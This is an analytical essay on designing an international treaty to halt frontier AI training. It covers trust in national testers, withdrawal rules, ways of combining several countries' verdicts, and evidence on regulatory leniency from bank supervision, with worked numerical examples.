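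In Green and Porter's cartel model, firms agree to restrict output and set a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of weeks and then resume the restricted output. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the length of the war are well chosen, overproducing is unprofitable and no firm does it. Price wars still happen, because low demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5 percent chance each week of falling below the trigger, and each fall is followed by ten weeks of competition. That cartel has a price war about once a year even though no member cheats. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

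Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat and that the low price must have come from weak demand, yet it joins the price war anyway. If the firms let one low price pass, they would have to let the next one pass too, and then restricting output would no longer be in anyone's interest.

Under a halt treaty, a suspension or a round of retaliation would not prove that a country had cheated or that the treaty was failing. A treaty might specify that if a country's tester goes twenty tests without a finding, the other members may suspend their obligations for three months. Honest testers would sometimes trigger this suspension, but if the other members never carried it out, it would not deter lenient testing.

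When a price war ends, the firms are roughly where they were, but three months of unrestricted training leave behind a more capable model, which no one can untrain. Suspending the halt is therefore a poor punishment in an AI treaty, and something reversible, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in chip deliveries, would probably work better. A treaty can also aim its response at one country, while firms in the price-war model can only punish every member at once. Porter found that under the best cartel agreement, members accept less than the full monopoly profit in good times so that price wars are rarer and shorter. By analogy, a halt rule slightly looser than the ideal one might last longer.

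### Signals that only one side sees

Green and Porter's arrangement works only if every firm sees the same price, because otherwise the firms could not agree on whether a price war was on. Other cartels have had different information. In the setting Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study, the quantities that firms sell are public but their prices are private. Members of one real cartel in effect paid for a shared signal by hiring an international accounting firm to audit each other's sales reports.

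False signs of cheating can do more damage to a treaty when each country relies on its own sources than when both see the same evidence. Suppose honest behaviour produces a false sign of cheating in 5 percent of quarters. If both countries see the same sign, both know when a punishment starts and when it ends. If each country has its own sources, and each independently gets a false sign 5 percent of the time, at least one sees something suspicious in 9.75 percent of quarters, and in 9.5 percent only one does. If country A retaliates in one of those quarters, country B takes it for unprovoked cheating and retaliates in turn. Knowing this, A may overlook the sign, but then B has less to fear from actually cheating.

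Home testing produces private signals, because each government knows how hard its own tester looked but has only intelligence reports and published summaries about the other tester. Each government can sincerely believe that it has been honest and the other has not. A treaty can reduce the problem by naming in advance the evidence that counts. For instance, both sides could receive, at the same time, a common log of tests run, staff hours spent on elicitation and results. The two governments would then have the same record to argue about, although this would not prevent leniency.

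### Enough access to verify, too much to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse inspections that could reduce mistrust. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and another decides whether to tolerate this, fight or offer a deal. The first state can accept monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect but also reveals other things, such as weaknesses that the other side could exploit in a war.

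A deal then has to meet a transparency requirement, that monitoring would probably catch cheating in time, and a security requirement, that monitoring not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection posed no security risk, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. If inspection is very revealing, one side needs more monitoring than the other can accept, and there is no deal. Their main model contains no false alarms, but they note that a higher rate of them makes agreements harder to sustain, since a state that complies may be punished anyway.

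Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their most striking case, and it closely resembles the example of the clean record. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It still obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. The lack of direct evidence for weapons did little to reassure them, because Iraq had previously hidden its programmes well and they expected it to do so again. In 2002 the intelligence community concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing.

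The trade-off can also explain which weapons states agree to limit. Between the world wars the great powers agreed on limits for large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count from outside the yard. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies. Britain resisted the necessary inspections, partly because they would have exposed how low its stocks of war material had become. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to inspect intermediate-range missiles until American negotiators narrowed the inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

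AI testing seems to be a difficult case. A model is easier to hide than a battleship, and it has close civilian equivalents, which Coe and Vaynman expect to make cheating harder to distinguish from compliance. The fear of leaked trade secrets, which already favours home testing, is a security concern of this kind. Gan's calculation omits it and includes only the resources spent on monitoring, so the agreement in that example could fail sooner than month 18.9.

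An equivalent of the factory sensor may be possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. A foreign tester could run its tests inside one without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the test questions. The same checks could confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions soon but doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. They add that security would not make the tests effective, because the science of evaluation is young. A tester working this way might be unable to fine-tune the model freely or study its internals, and then a clean result would be weak evidence about what the model can do.

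A neutral inspector could report only whether a state is complying and keep everything else secret. Coe and Vaynman write that, in principle, this removes the trade-off between transparency and security entirely. But both states must trust the inspector to disclose any cheating it finds and to keep spies out. Members would not trust a body to disclose cheating if they suspected it of shielding one country's firms, so moving the testing to an international organisation might not remove the suspicion of leniency.

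### How countries would leave

Recent proposals for AI agreements have begun to cover withdrawal, and they disagree about how easy it should be. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines eight treaties or treaty pairs on weapons and the environment and finds that none defines a condition under which the whole treaty would end because its purpose had been met. Most only set out how an unhappy member may leave. The paper recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safely loosening the limits. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

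The paper supports a withdrawal clause mainly because countries outside the treaty might catch up while members hold back. It would omit the clause if no outsider could do this. It gives less attention to members leaving because they no longer believe another member's tests, though its five-year fixed term would help with that too. A government needs less trust to commit for five years than to commit indefinitely. At four models a year, the clean-record example still reaches its breaking point within the term, but only in the fifth year.

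*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* also considers loosening the limits if AI causes no serious incidents for some time, but rates the absence of incidents as weak evidence of safety. A party that wanted to keep the limits could stage incidents, and one that wanted to end them would have reason to hide real ones. A treaty that used a lack of reported incidents to decide when to relax the limits would therefore face the same ambiguity as one that used it as a basis for trust.

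The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. Its withdrawal article requires 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and help the others certify that it will be unable to train dangerous AI afterwards. After leaving, it can still face "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues justify these barriers by the risk that one departure would set off others.

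If leaving carries a loss of L, the threshold in the staying condition falls to (S − L)/(B + S). With L = 5 it falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and A stays until the twenty-ninth clean test. But if leaving is too hard, a government that no longer trusts its rival can stay in name and tell its own tester to go easy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. A twelve-month notice period also requires a government to keep complying for a long time with a treaty it believes the other side is breaking. In Gan's example, a cheating follower could catch the leader within those twelve months at any point in the pause, so a frightened leader would probably skip the notice. A four-month period would be shorter than the follower's catch-up time for at least the first two years. With a short notice period,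 some members will leave who might have calmed down given longer, but they leave openly, which is probably better than training in secret.

### Treaties that outlast suspicion

Mutual suspicion doesn't always end a treaty. Doping controls in sport have lasted through decades of it, and the Biological Weapons Convention may be the best example between states. None of its 189 parties has ever withdrawn, though any of them may do so with three months' notice. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating it, Russia has accused the United States, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation while president of Russia.

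The likely reason is that S is small in the staying condition. A state that complies while another secretly keeps biological weapons can still deter their use with its other forces, and leaving would bring it disgrace and little benefit. Where S is zero or less, a country should stay however little it trusts the others. A larger B also lowers the threshold, but more gradually. If A gained 40 from an honest treaty instead of 10, its threshold would be 0.27, and it would stay until the thirty-eighth clean test. A government that expected an uncontrolled race to end in disaster for everyone might see both a larger gain from the treaty and a smaller loss from a partly cheated one.

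The withdrawals in the same survey point the same way, though there are only a handful. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President Bush argued that the treaty prevented defences against terrorists and hostile states, and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. North Korea, leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the IAEA. Neither complaint was mainly about a partner cheating on limits that the complaining state was keeping. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, is closer to the model, because Russia alleged American non-compliance when it suspended its participation. States often give reasons that suit them, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of their motives.

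A treaty can also survive without stopping the conduct it bans. The Biological Weapons Convention kept its members while at least one large member was violating it, and a halt treaty in the same condition would keep its members while training continued. S is also probably large for frontier AI, which weakens the comparison further. A country that halts while its rival trains may fall behind in a technology with many economic and military uses.

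Trust can also recover, and one reported danger raises it much more than one clean test lowers it. In the example, a strict tester is four times as likely as a lenient one to report a danger in any given test (8 percent against 2), so one report quadruples the odds that the tester is strict. This offsets about twenty-two clean tests. If B's tester reports a danger in a domestic model after twenty clean results, A's belief that the tester is strict rises from 0.53 to 0.82, slightly above its starting value.

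If one model in ten is dangerous, a strict tester would make such a report about once in every twelve or thirteen tests, and trust in it would tend to grow. But if models are safer than A believes, with fewer than about one in eighteen dangerous, even a strict tester's reputation tends to decline. A testing body could partly compensate by publishing results that fall short of the halt threshold, such as a model completing four of the five steps in a cyberattack. These results would be more common than full findings and would not halt training, so the government would have less reason to suppress them.

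A government might stage a finding to make its testers look strict. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks at a related difficulty, in which a state that may soon hold a decisive advantage through AI tries to convince a rival that it would not abuse that advantage, so that the rival doesn't attack first. The paper adapts older models of how states signal their willingness to fight. The usual lesson of such models is that a signal persuades only if a state that was pretending would lose too much by sending it. A government gives up little by reporting a danger in a minor model that its developer was about to abandon. If lenient testers did this often enough to raise their reporting rate from 2 to 5 percent, a finding would multiply the odds that testers are strict by only 1.6.

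A finding that halts a domestic champion's main training run is much harder to fake for show. Under a collective trigger, how convincing it is also depends on which country makes it. In the earlier example of reporting thresholds, the leading country lost 12 from a general halt and the laggard lost 2. A laggard could therefore stage a finding in one of its own models and lose little, while also stopping the leader's training. The same kind of finding is more convincing from the leader, because the leader loses more by making it.

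## Calculations for combining the verdicts of several countries' testers

A lagging country that stages a finding can stop the leader's training only if one country's report is enough to trigger the halt. Requiring two or three testers to agree prevents this, but it may let a lenient home tester block a halt that everyone else thinks is justified. The harm from either bias therefore depends on the decision rule.

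### Three testers and one model

Suppose three testers examine the same frontier model: one from the developer's own country, one from a country with little at stake, and one from a rival. The figures here are invented. The home tester fails 30 percent of dangerous models and 1 percent of safe ones. The neutral tester fails 80 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. The rival, which loses less from a halt than the leader does, fails 95 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones. For now, assume that each tester reaches its verdict independently.

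If any one report triggers the halt, a dangerous model gets through only when all three testers miss it. The chance of that is 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.7 percent, so the rule catches 99.3 percent of dangerous models. A safe model avoids a halt only when all three testers pass it. The chance of that is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 65.8 percent, so the rule wrongly halts 34.2 percent of safe models.

If all three testers must report, the rule catches 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 22.8 percent, of dangerous models. The false alarm rate falls to 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.02 percent.

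If a halt requires reports from at least two of the three testers, it can happen in four ways. The home and neutral testers but not the rival report 1.2 percent of dangerous models, the home and rival testers but not the neutral one report 5.7 percent, the neutral and rival testers but not the home one report 53.2 percent, and all three report 22.8 percent. The rule therefore halts 82.9 percent of dangerous models. The same calculation for safe models shows that it halts 1.8 percent of them.

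The comparison of the rules assumes that one model in ten is dangerous and that missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The last column therefore counts 10 for each missed dangerous model and 1 for each false alarm.

| Who can bring about a halt | Dangerous models caught | Safe models failed | Loss per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home tester alone | 30.0% | 1.0% | 709 |
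| Neutral tester alone | 80.0% | 5.0% | 245 |
| Rival tester alone | 95.0% | 30.0% | 320 |
| Any one of the three | 99.3% | 34.2% | 314 |
| Any two of the three | 82.9% | 1.8% | 187 |
| All three together | 22.8% | 0.02% | 772 |
| Any two, but home can veto | 29.7% | 0.3% | 706 |

Requiring two of the three testers to agree before a halt leads to fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms than relying on the neutral tester alone, even though the other two testers are biased. Their biases run in opposite directions. The neutral tester and the rival can outvote a lenient home tester, and the rival's accusations can't trigger a halt unless another tester agrees. If all three must agree, dangers are missed more often than with the home tester alone, because any one tester who misses the danger can prevent the halt.

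The usual argument for pooling is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a majority is more often right than a single voter and becomes nearly infallible as the group grows. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) lists its assumptions: every voter is equally likely to be right and is right more than half the time, errors are independent, and a simple majority decides. A home tester that catches 30 percent of dangerous models is not right often enough to meet these assumptions. Three such testers deciding by majority would catch only 21.6 percent, fewer than one tester alone. A treaty that pools the testers of several friendly countries, each lenient toward the same developer, could therefore catch fewer dangerous models than a single tester would.

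The choice between halting on one country's report and requiring two depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to stop a safe one. Per 1,000 models, halting on one report catches about 16 more dangerous models and stops about 291 more safe ones, so it is better only if a missed danger does more than about 18 times the harm of a false alarm. In the earlier example of a collective halt, two countries each lost 1,000 in a catastrophe and 5 in a halt, and the halt removed nine tenths of the risk. With those figures, halting a model that carries a 4 percent danger saves each country an expected 36 and loses it 5. Missing that model is therefore a net loss of 31, about six times the 5 lost in a false alarm, so requiring two of three reports is the better rule. If dangerous models carry a risk above roughly 10 percent, one report should be enough.

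That conclusion leaves out the effect of frequent false alarms on a treaty. If testers examine eight frontier models a year, the "any one" rule produces about two and a half unjustified general halts every year, while the two-of-three rule produces one every seven or eight years. Governments would probably abandon the "any one" rule long before it produced a justified halt.

### Vetoes

The two-of-three rule limits the damage a lenient home tester can do. If the home tester never reported anything, the other two would still catch 76 percent of dangerous models. If it were as strict as the neutral tester, the three would catch 94 percent. Its leniency lowers that share by 11 percentage points, compared with 50 when the home tester decides alone.

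Giving the home country a veto over halts removes this protection, because the panel can then catch no more dangers than that country is willing to admit. With the figures above, the panel catches 29.7 percent of dangers, slightly fewer than the home tester catches alone, and adding ten more neutral testers would not raise this above 30 percent.

The Executive Council's veto in the MIRI draft treaty works this way. Scher and colleagues also require consensus for the council's own decisions, including approval of challenge inspections (inspections made on suspicion). On a plain reading, a member could block an inspection of its own territory as well as a halt. Scher and colleagues designed the structure to let the technical body act quickly, and it can do so provided no member objects afterwards.

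A veto is more visible than a lenient test because the government has to object openly to a finding that other countries have already made. If embarrassment kept the government from vetoing in half the cases where its own tester found nothing and the other two reported a danger, the panel would catch 56 percent of dangerous models.

### When the neutral tester isn't neutral

Suppose the home tester never reports a danger and the rival always does. Under a two-of-three rule, the neutral tester then decides every case, at its own rates of 80 and 5 percent. Posner and de Figueiredo (2004), in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, raise the same possibility for the court, which hears disputes between states. They found that its judges vote for their own state 85 to 90 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a party they have no connection to. If only the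 two disputing states' judges were biased, their votes would cancel out and the other thirteen or so would decide the case. A state without a judge on the court can appoint one for its case.

Posner and de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges also favour states close to their own in wealth and political system. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, finds that judges divide along lines similar to those of their home states in the UN General Assembly. Judges can disagree for good legal reasons, and the correct ruling is rarely obvious, so voting patterns are only indirect evidence of bias. Still, a treaty should not assume that a third country is neutral just because it has no frontier developer.

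If the supposedly neutral tester belongs to the home country's bloc and copies the home tester's verdict, the two control the panel, which then performs as the home tester does alone, catching 30 percent with 1 percent false alarms. If it copies the rival's verdict instead, any accusation by the rival gets a majority, and the false alarm rate returns to 30 percent.

Countries can also trade votes from one case to the next. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French figure-skating judge said her federation had pressed her to vote for a Russian pair in exchange for a Russian vote in ice dancing, though she later withdrew the statement. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, reports his earlier estimate that having a compatriot on the panel also raised a skater's marks from the other judges. The compatriot's own mark accounted for only 25 to 30 percent of the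 total advantage. On a testing panel, a country's influence could likewise come mostly from other members who expect a favour when their own country's model is tested. Such trades need repeated cases and known partners, and a treaty with few members and developers would have both.

### Errors that testers share

The calculation so far makes the optimistic assumption that the three verdicts are independent. Testers from different countries may all see the model through the same interface, for the same few days, on terms the developer sets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to frontier systems still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending questions and reading answers. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which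 the UK institute and the testing organisation Apollo had less than a week to evaluate. They argue that deeper access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms.

Suppose the same dangers are hard for every tester to detect. The rival misses only the most obscure 5 percent, the neutral tester misses the most obscure 20 percent, and the home tester misses all but the most obvious 30 percent. Each tester's own error rates are unchanged, but the rival now reports every danger that the neutral tester reports, and the home tester reports none that the neutral tester misses. The two-of-three rule therefore catches 80 percent of dangers. If false alarms overlap in the same way, they rise from 1.8 to 5 percent. The panel then performs the same as the neutral tester alone, and its loss rises from 187 to 245. If errors overlap like this for half of all models, the loss is 216.

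A blind spot shared by all the testers does more harm. If the developer's interface hides the danger in one dangerous model in four, for instance because it doesn't allow fine-tuning, no decision rule can catch more than 75 percent of dangerous models, and the two-of-three rule's detection rate falls to 62 percent. A unanimous pass also becomes much less reliable. A model that all three testers clear has about one chance in 24 of being dangerous, compared with about one in 850 when the testers err independently.

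Shared tools have the same effect as shared access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes and found that in each one the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the test of AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If several institutes accept the same flawed scoring tool, they share a single error, regardless of how many sign the report.

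Testers also increasingly use AI to read the evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If national testing bodies do this with similar models, their mistakes will tend to coincide. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) draws on 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to misleading questions. On a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones, pairs of openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. Repeated runs of a single model were close to 1, so asking it three times gained almost nothing.

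Li and Hai also give a formula for the limit of majority voting. If judges are each right 80 percent of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of them would be wrong about 14 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one judge. No one has measured this correlation for government testers, who have their own staff and secret information, so the example shows only that such a limit is possible. Li and Hai also found that about 82 percent of the improvement over simple majority voting came from choosing the threshold according to how much harm each of the two errors does, and the rest from modelling the correlation. Treaty drafters who judge those harms roughly right will therefore get most of the benefit.

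The practical remedy is to make the testers differ in how they test. Each could design its own tests, and the developer could give each one separate fine-tuning access. This costs more than one shared test suite and, partly by design, makes disagreements more common.

### Testers who know the rule

Austen-Smith and Banks showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996) that voters may have reason to vote against their own evidence even when they all want the same outcome. A vote matters only when it changes the result, so a careful voter considers what must be true when that happens.

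Suppose that, under the unanimity rule, all three testers want the right answer and consider a missed danger ten times as bad as a needless halt. They should then favor halting whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or 9 percent. Suppose also that the neutral tester has found nothing. Its vote can change the outcome only if both of the others have reported a danger. Before any test, the odds of danger are 1 to 9. A report from the home tester multiplies them by 30, because that tester reports 30 percent of dangerous models and 1 percent of safe ones. A report from the rival multiplies them by about 3.2, and the neutral tester's negative result multiplies them by 0.21. The odds come to about 2.2 to 1, a 69 percent chance of danger. This is above the 9 percent threshold, so the neutral tester should report a danger that it did not find.

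If the neutral tester always reports, the rival can infer that its own vote matters only when the home tester has reported too. In that case the chance of danger is 19 percent even if the rival has found nothing, so the rival should also report. The result then depends only on the home tester's verdict. The panel catches 30 percent of dangers, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, more than sixty times the rate expected from unanimity.

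Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that requiring a jury to be unanimous can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested this in a laboratory with groups of three or six. Under unanimity, many people voted to convict against their own evidence, though the theory predicted individual votes better than group verdicts.

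Requiring two of the three testers to report danger removes the problem in this example. A rival tester that has found nothing and knows its vote is decisive puts the chance of danger at about 8 percent, below the 9 percent at which halting is worthwhile. The neutral and home testers put it at about 5 percent, so all three do best to report what they found. The margin is thin, and different costs or error rates would bring back the temptation to misreport.

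National testers don't all want the same outcome. Under a unanimity rule, a home tester whose government wants training to continue will use its vote to block the halt. A treaty that relies on unanimity therefore has to deal with strategic voting as well as home leniency.

### Who leads the test and who sees the votes

Treaty designers can also change who does the testing, or what the testers know. The table applies the same costs to five arrangements.

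| Arrangement | Dangerous models caught | Safe models failed | Loss per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tester, drawn at random from the three | 68.3% | 12.0% | 425 |
| One tester, by fixed rotation, if developers time half their dangerous models for the home turn | 49.2% | 12.0% | 616 |
| Two of three, with each country's vote kept secret | 82.9% or less | 1.8% or more | 187 or more |
| Two of three, with the developer's identity perfectly hidden | 89.6% | 0.7% | 111 |
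| A standing neutral body | 80.0% | 5.0% | 245 |

Random assignment changes only the chance that a developer gets a friendly tester, leaving each tester as biased as before. At 709, it is a large improvement on using the home tester alone, and excluding the home country from the draw would reduce the figure to 282. Random assignment also makes trading favours harder, since no country knows when its turn will come. Regulators have assigned pollution auditors this way.

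Rotation gives the same average as a random draw if developers ignore the calendar. But under a fixed order, a developer knows when its own country's tester will be in charge, and can start a months-long training run a little earlier or later to take advantage of that. Countries can also trade leniency, with each being lenient toward the other's developers when its turn comes.

The developer's identity could be hidden from the testers or only from the people who score the results. If testers didn't know whose model they were examining, the home and rival testers might both behave like the neutral one, and the two-of-three rule would then have the lowest loss in the table. But there are so few frontier developers that testers could probably guess, and the deep access needed for a thorough test would reveal the developer. Blinding the scorers is more feasible. They could read transcripts with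 names removed, while a separate team handles the model.

Hiding how each country voted is easier but probably less effective. After the 2002 scandal, skating's governing body stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark, so that judges could break a corrupt promise without being caught. Zitzewitz compared events before and after the change and found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20 percent. The increase was not statistically significant, but the average panel had also grown from 8.4 to 11.1 judges, which should have diluted the effect. Secrecy also made bias harder for outsiders to see, and the evidence suggests that this at least offset the benefit.

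The same reform discarded some marks at random so that a bloc could not be sure of controlling the result, but this also added noise. In the pairs event at the 2006 world championships, silver and bronze would have swapped if every mark had counted. The noise is much worse on a panel of three. If the treaty discarded one tester's verdict at random and required both of the other testers to report a model, it would catch only 43 percent of dangerous models.

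A standing neutral body removes both national biases, but it may see less of the model than the home tester does. With false alarms still at 5 percent, it would beat the home tester alone if it caught more than about 34 percent of dangers, so it could lose more than half its detection rate and still do better. The body must actually be neutral, which depends partly on who chooses its staff. In Zitzewitz's earlier work, national skating federations tended to pick the judges with the largest past bias toward their own skaters, while in ski jumping, a central body picked those with the smallest. A body staffed by government nominees might end up with biased testers, as skating did with judges.

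His results also suggest where bias would persist. Having a compatriot on the panel raised the subjective marks but did not affect the base values, which a formula set, or the deductions for obvious faults such as falls. In AI testing, a logged break-in is most like a fall, and a judgment about whether a model was trying to deceive is most like an artistic mark. Arrangements that reduce bias are therefore most useful for misalignment findings.

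### Short pauses for disputed findings

All the rules so far have two outcomes, a full halt or none. A treaty could add a third, a brief pause in training. If two or three testers report a danger, there is a full halt. If exactly one does, training pauses while a new tester examines the same version of the model, and a full halt follows only if that tester also reports a danger. Suppose the retest is as accurate as the neutral tester, at 80 and 5 percent, and independent of the first round, and that the pause causes a tenth of the loss of a full halt.

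Exactly one tester reports a danger in 16.4 percent of dangerous models and 32.3 percent of safe ones. The retest confirms the danger in four fifths of the dangerous models among these disputed cases, which raises the share of dangerous models caught to 96 percent. It also wrongly confirms a danger in one in twenty of the disputed safe models, so the share of safe models fully halted rises from 1.8 to 3.4 percent.

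Per 1,000 models, the "any one" rule imposes 307 unjustified halts, for a loss of 307. The graded rule imposes 31 unjustified halts and 291 short pauses on safe models. If each pause counts as a tenth of a halt, the pauses add 29, and the loss from false alarms is 60. That is about a fifth of the loss under the "any one" rule, and the graded rule catches almost as many dangers. Including missed dangers, the graded rule's total loss is 100, compared with 187 for the two-of-three rule. The graded rule remains better than the two-of-three rule as long as a pause counts as less than about 40 percent of a full halt.

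These figures depend heavily on the retest being independent. If the new tester uses the same interface and the same tests, it will tend to repeat the first round's mistakes. A retest that always sided with the majority would give the same results as the two-of-three rule, but with added pauses. The new tester should therefore get more time and deeper access than the first-round testers had. It would also help to give the same frozen version of the model to two laboratories that don't communicate, as inspectors do when they split a chemical sample.

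A graded rule may also make the testers more honest. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that sincere voting can again be each juror's best choice when a divided jury leads to a mistrial or when jurors can talk before they vote, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. A disputed finding that leads to a retest resembles a mistrial, because disagreement no longer counts as a pass.

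Retests also provide evidence about the testers, while a clean record provides very little. In the earlier example, a strict tester missed 20 percent of dangerous models and a lenient one missed 80 percent. If a retest establishes that a model the home tester passed is dangerous, the odds that the tester is strict fall to a quarter of their previous value. It would take twenty-two clean tests to lower the odds as much. A government that expects its tester to be judged this way has a reason to let it look harder the first time.

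A rival could abuse the rule by reporting a danger in every model, which would raise the number of safe models paused from about 290 to about 850 per 1,000. Even without this abuse, most disputed findings would be lone reports from the rival. As with a full halt, the pause burdens the accuser only if it applies to every member's frontier training. A treaty could also charge the cost of a failed accusation to the country that made it, or limit each country to a few a year, though a country that had used up its allowance could not report a real danger.

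## Measured leniency: bank supervisors and pollution auditors

Those calculations used invented error rates. Real error rates are hard to measure because two testers seldom examine the same thing. If one state's supervisors find fewer problems than another's, its banks may simply be sounder, or banks with something to hide may have moved there. A few researchers have found settings in which two authorities judge the same bank, borrower or chimney, so any difference in their verdicts comes mostly from the authorities themselves.

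### One bank, two supervisors

An American bank with a state charter has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). To reduce paperwork, the Riegle Act of 1994 let them alternate examinations, 12 months apart (18 for smaller banks). Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5. The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge or open branches.

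Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this alternation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare state and federal examiners. The examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, regardless of the bank's condition, so over many banks and years both see the same banks in the same average condition. The researchers compared each bank only with itself, across about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners gave ratings that were worse by about a tenth of a point. Most banks keep the same rating for years, so this difference is about a third of the usual variation in one bank's rating.

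The gap is easier to see in the examinations that changed a rating.

| Rating changes, 1996–2010 | By the federal examiner | By the state examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, all banks | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades, banks shared with the Federal Reserve | 476 (73%) | 179 (27%) |
| Downgrades, banks shared with the FDIC | 3,189 (60%) | 2,102 (40%) |
| Upgrades, all banks | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

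Agarwal and colleagues describe federal examiners as almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank. The ratio calculated from the counts is 1.6 for all banks and 2.7 for those shared with the Federal Reserve. Because the states also issued more of the upgrades, the average rating worsened after each federal visit and partly recovered after the next state visit.

A ratio of 1.6 is much smaller than the fourfold difference between strict and lenient testers in the clean-record example. If the lenient tester in that example caught 50 percent of dangerous models instead of 20 percent, country A would stay in the treaty until the thirty-first clean test rather than the sixteenth. The comparison is loose, because a downgrade is a judgment, not proof of danger. Still, it suggests that ordinary leniency among professionals who apply the same rules erodes trust more slowly than the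 example implied.

Federal examiners could have been too harsh, so Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. A bank was about 40 percent more likely to end up in severe distress if its federal ratings had been worse than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. States with wide gaps between the two ratings also had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets there at deeper discounts. Federal strictness did not seem to reduce lending. These are correlations, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that the best number of troubled banks is not zero, but the results all suggest that state supervisors acted too late.

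Supervisors alternate only at banks that scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, and not at the largest banks. The estimates therefore come from cases where the stakes seemed low. Both supervisors work under the same federal law and courts, and neither the Federal Reserve nor the FDIC gains when an Ohio bank does badly. Because the outside examiner in this study is a common authority rather than a competitor, the results are evidence about home leniency but not about how severely a rival would examine.

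### One borrower, two banks

The euro area comes closer to the case of sovereign states. Each country supervised its own banks until November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of about 130 of the largest, mainly those with assets above €30 billion. National authorities continued to supervise the rest. The capital rules stayed the same for both groups. *Supranational supervision*, by Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig, examines the effects in Germany.

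Their measure is the risk weight, the share of a loan that counts when a bank works out how much capital it must hold. Before the change, the average weight at the larger German banks was 47 percent. At that weight and a required capital ratio of 10.5 percent, a €100 million loan requires about €4.9 million of capital. Large banks calculate these weights with their own models, which the supervisor must approve. A lenient supervisor can leave the weights too low without breaking any rule, much as a lenient testing body can accept a developer's weak elicitation.

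Haselmann and colleagues studied firms that borrowed both from a bank that moved to ECB supervision and from one that stayed under German supervision. Bad news about such a firm should raise its risk weight at both banks. After the ECB took over, a firm's risk weight rose by 7.1 percentage points more at the transferred banks, enough to raise the capital behind the €100 million loan to about €5.7 million. Loan losses did not change in the same way, so the transferred banks had not started to lend on worse terms. Among banks that all stayed under German supervision, the larger ones showed no such rise.

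The difference originated before 2014, when German supervisors allowed the larger banks to report weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, even though the larger banks' losses on those loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. After the change, the two groups reported about the same weights. This bears on the worry about rival severity, because the new supervisory teams included people from countries whose banks compete with German ones. If they had been trying to harm German banks, the transferred banks' weights should have risen above those of the smaller banks.

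### Who sits on a joint team

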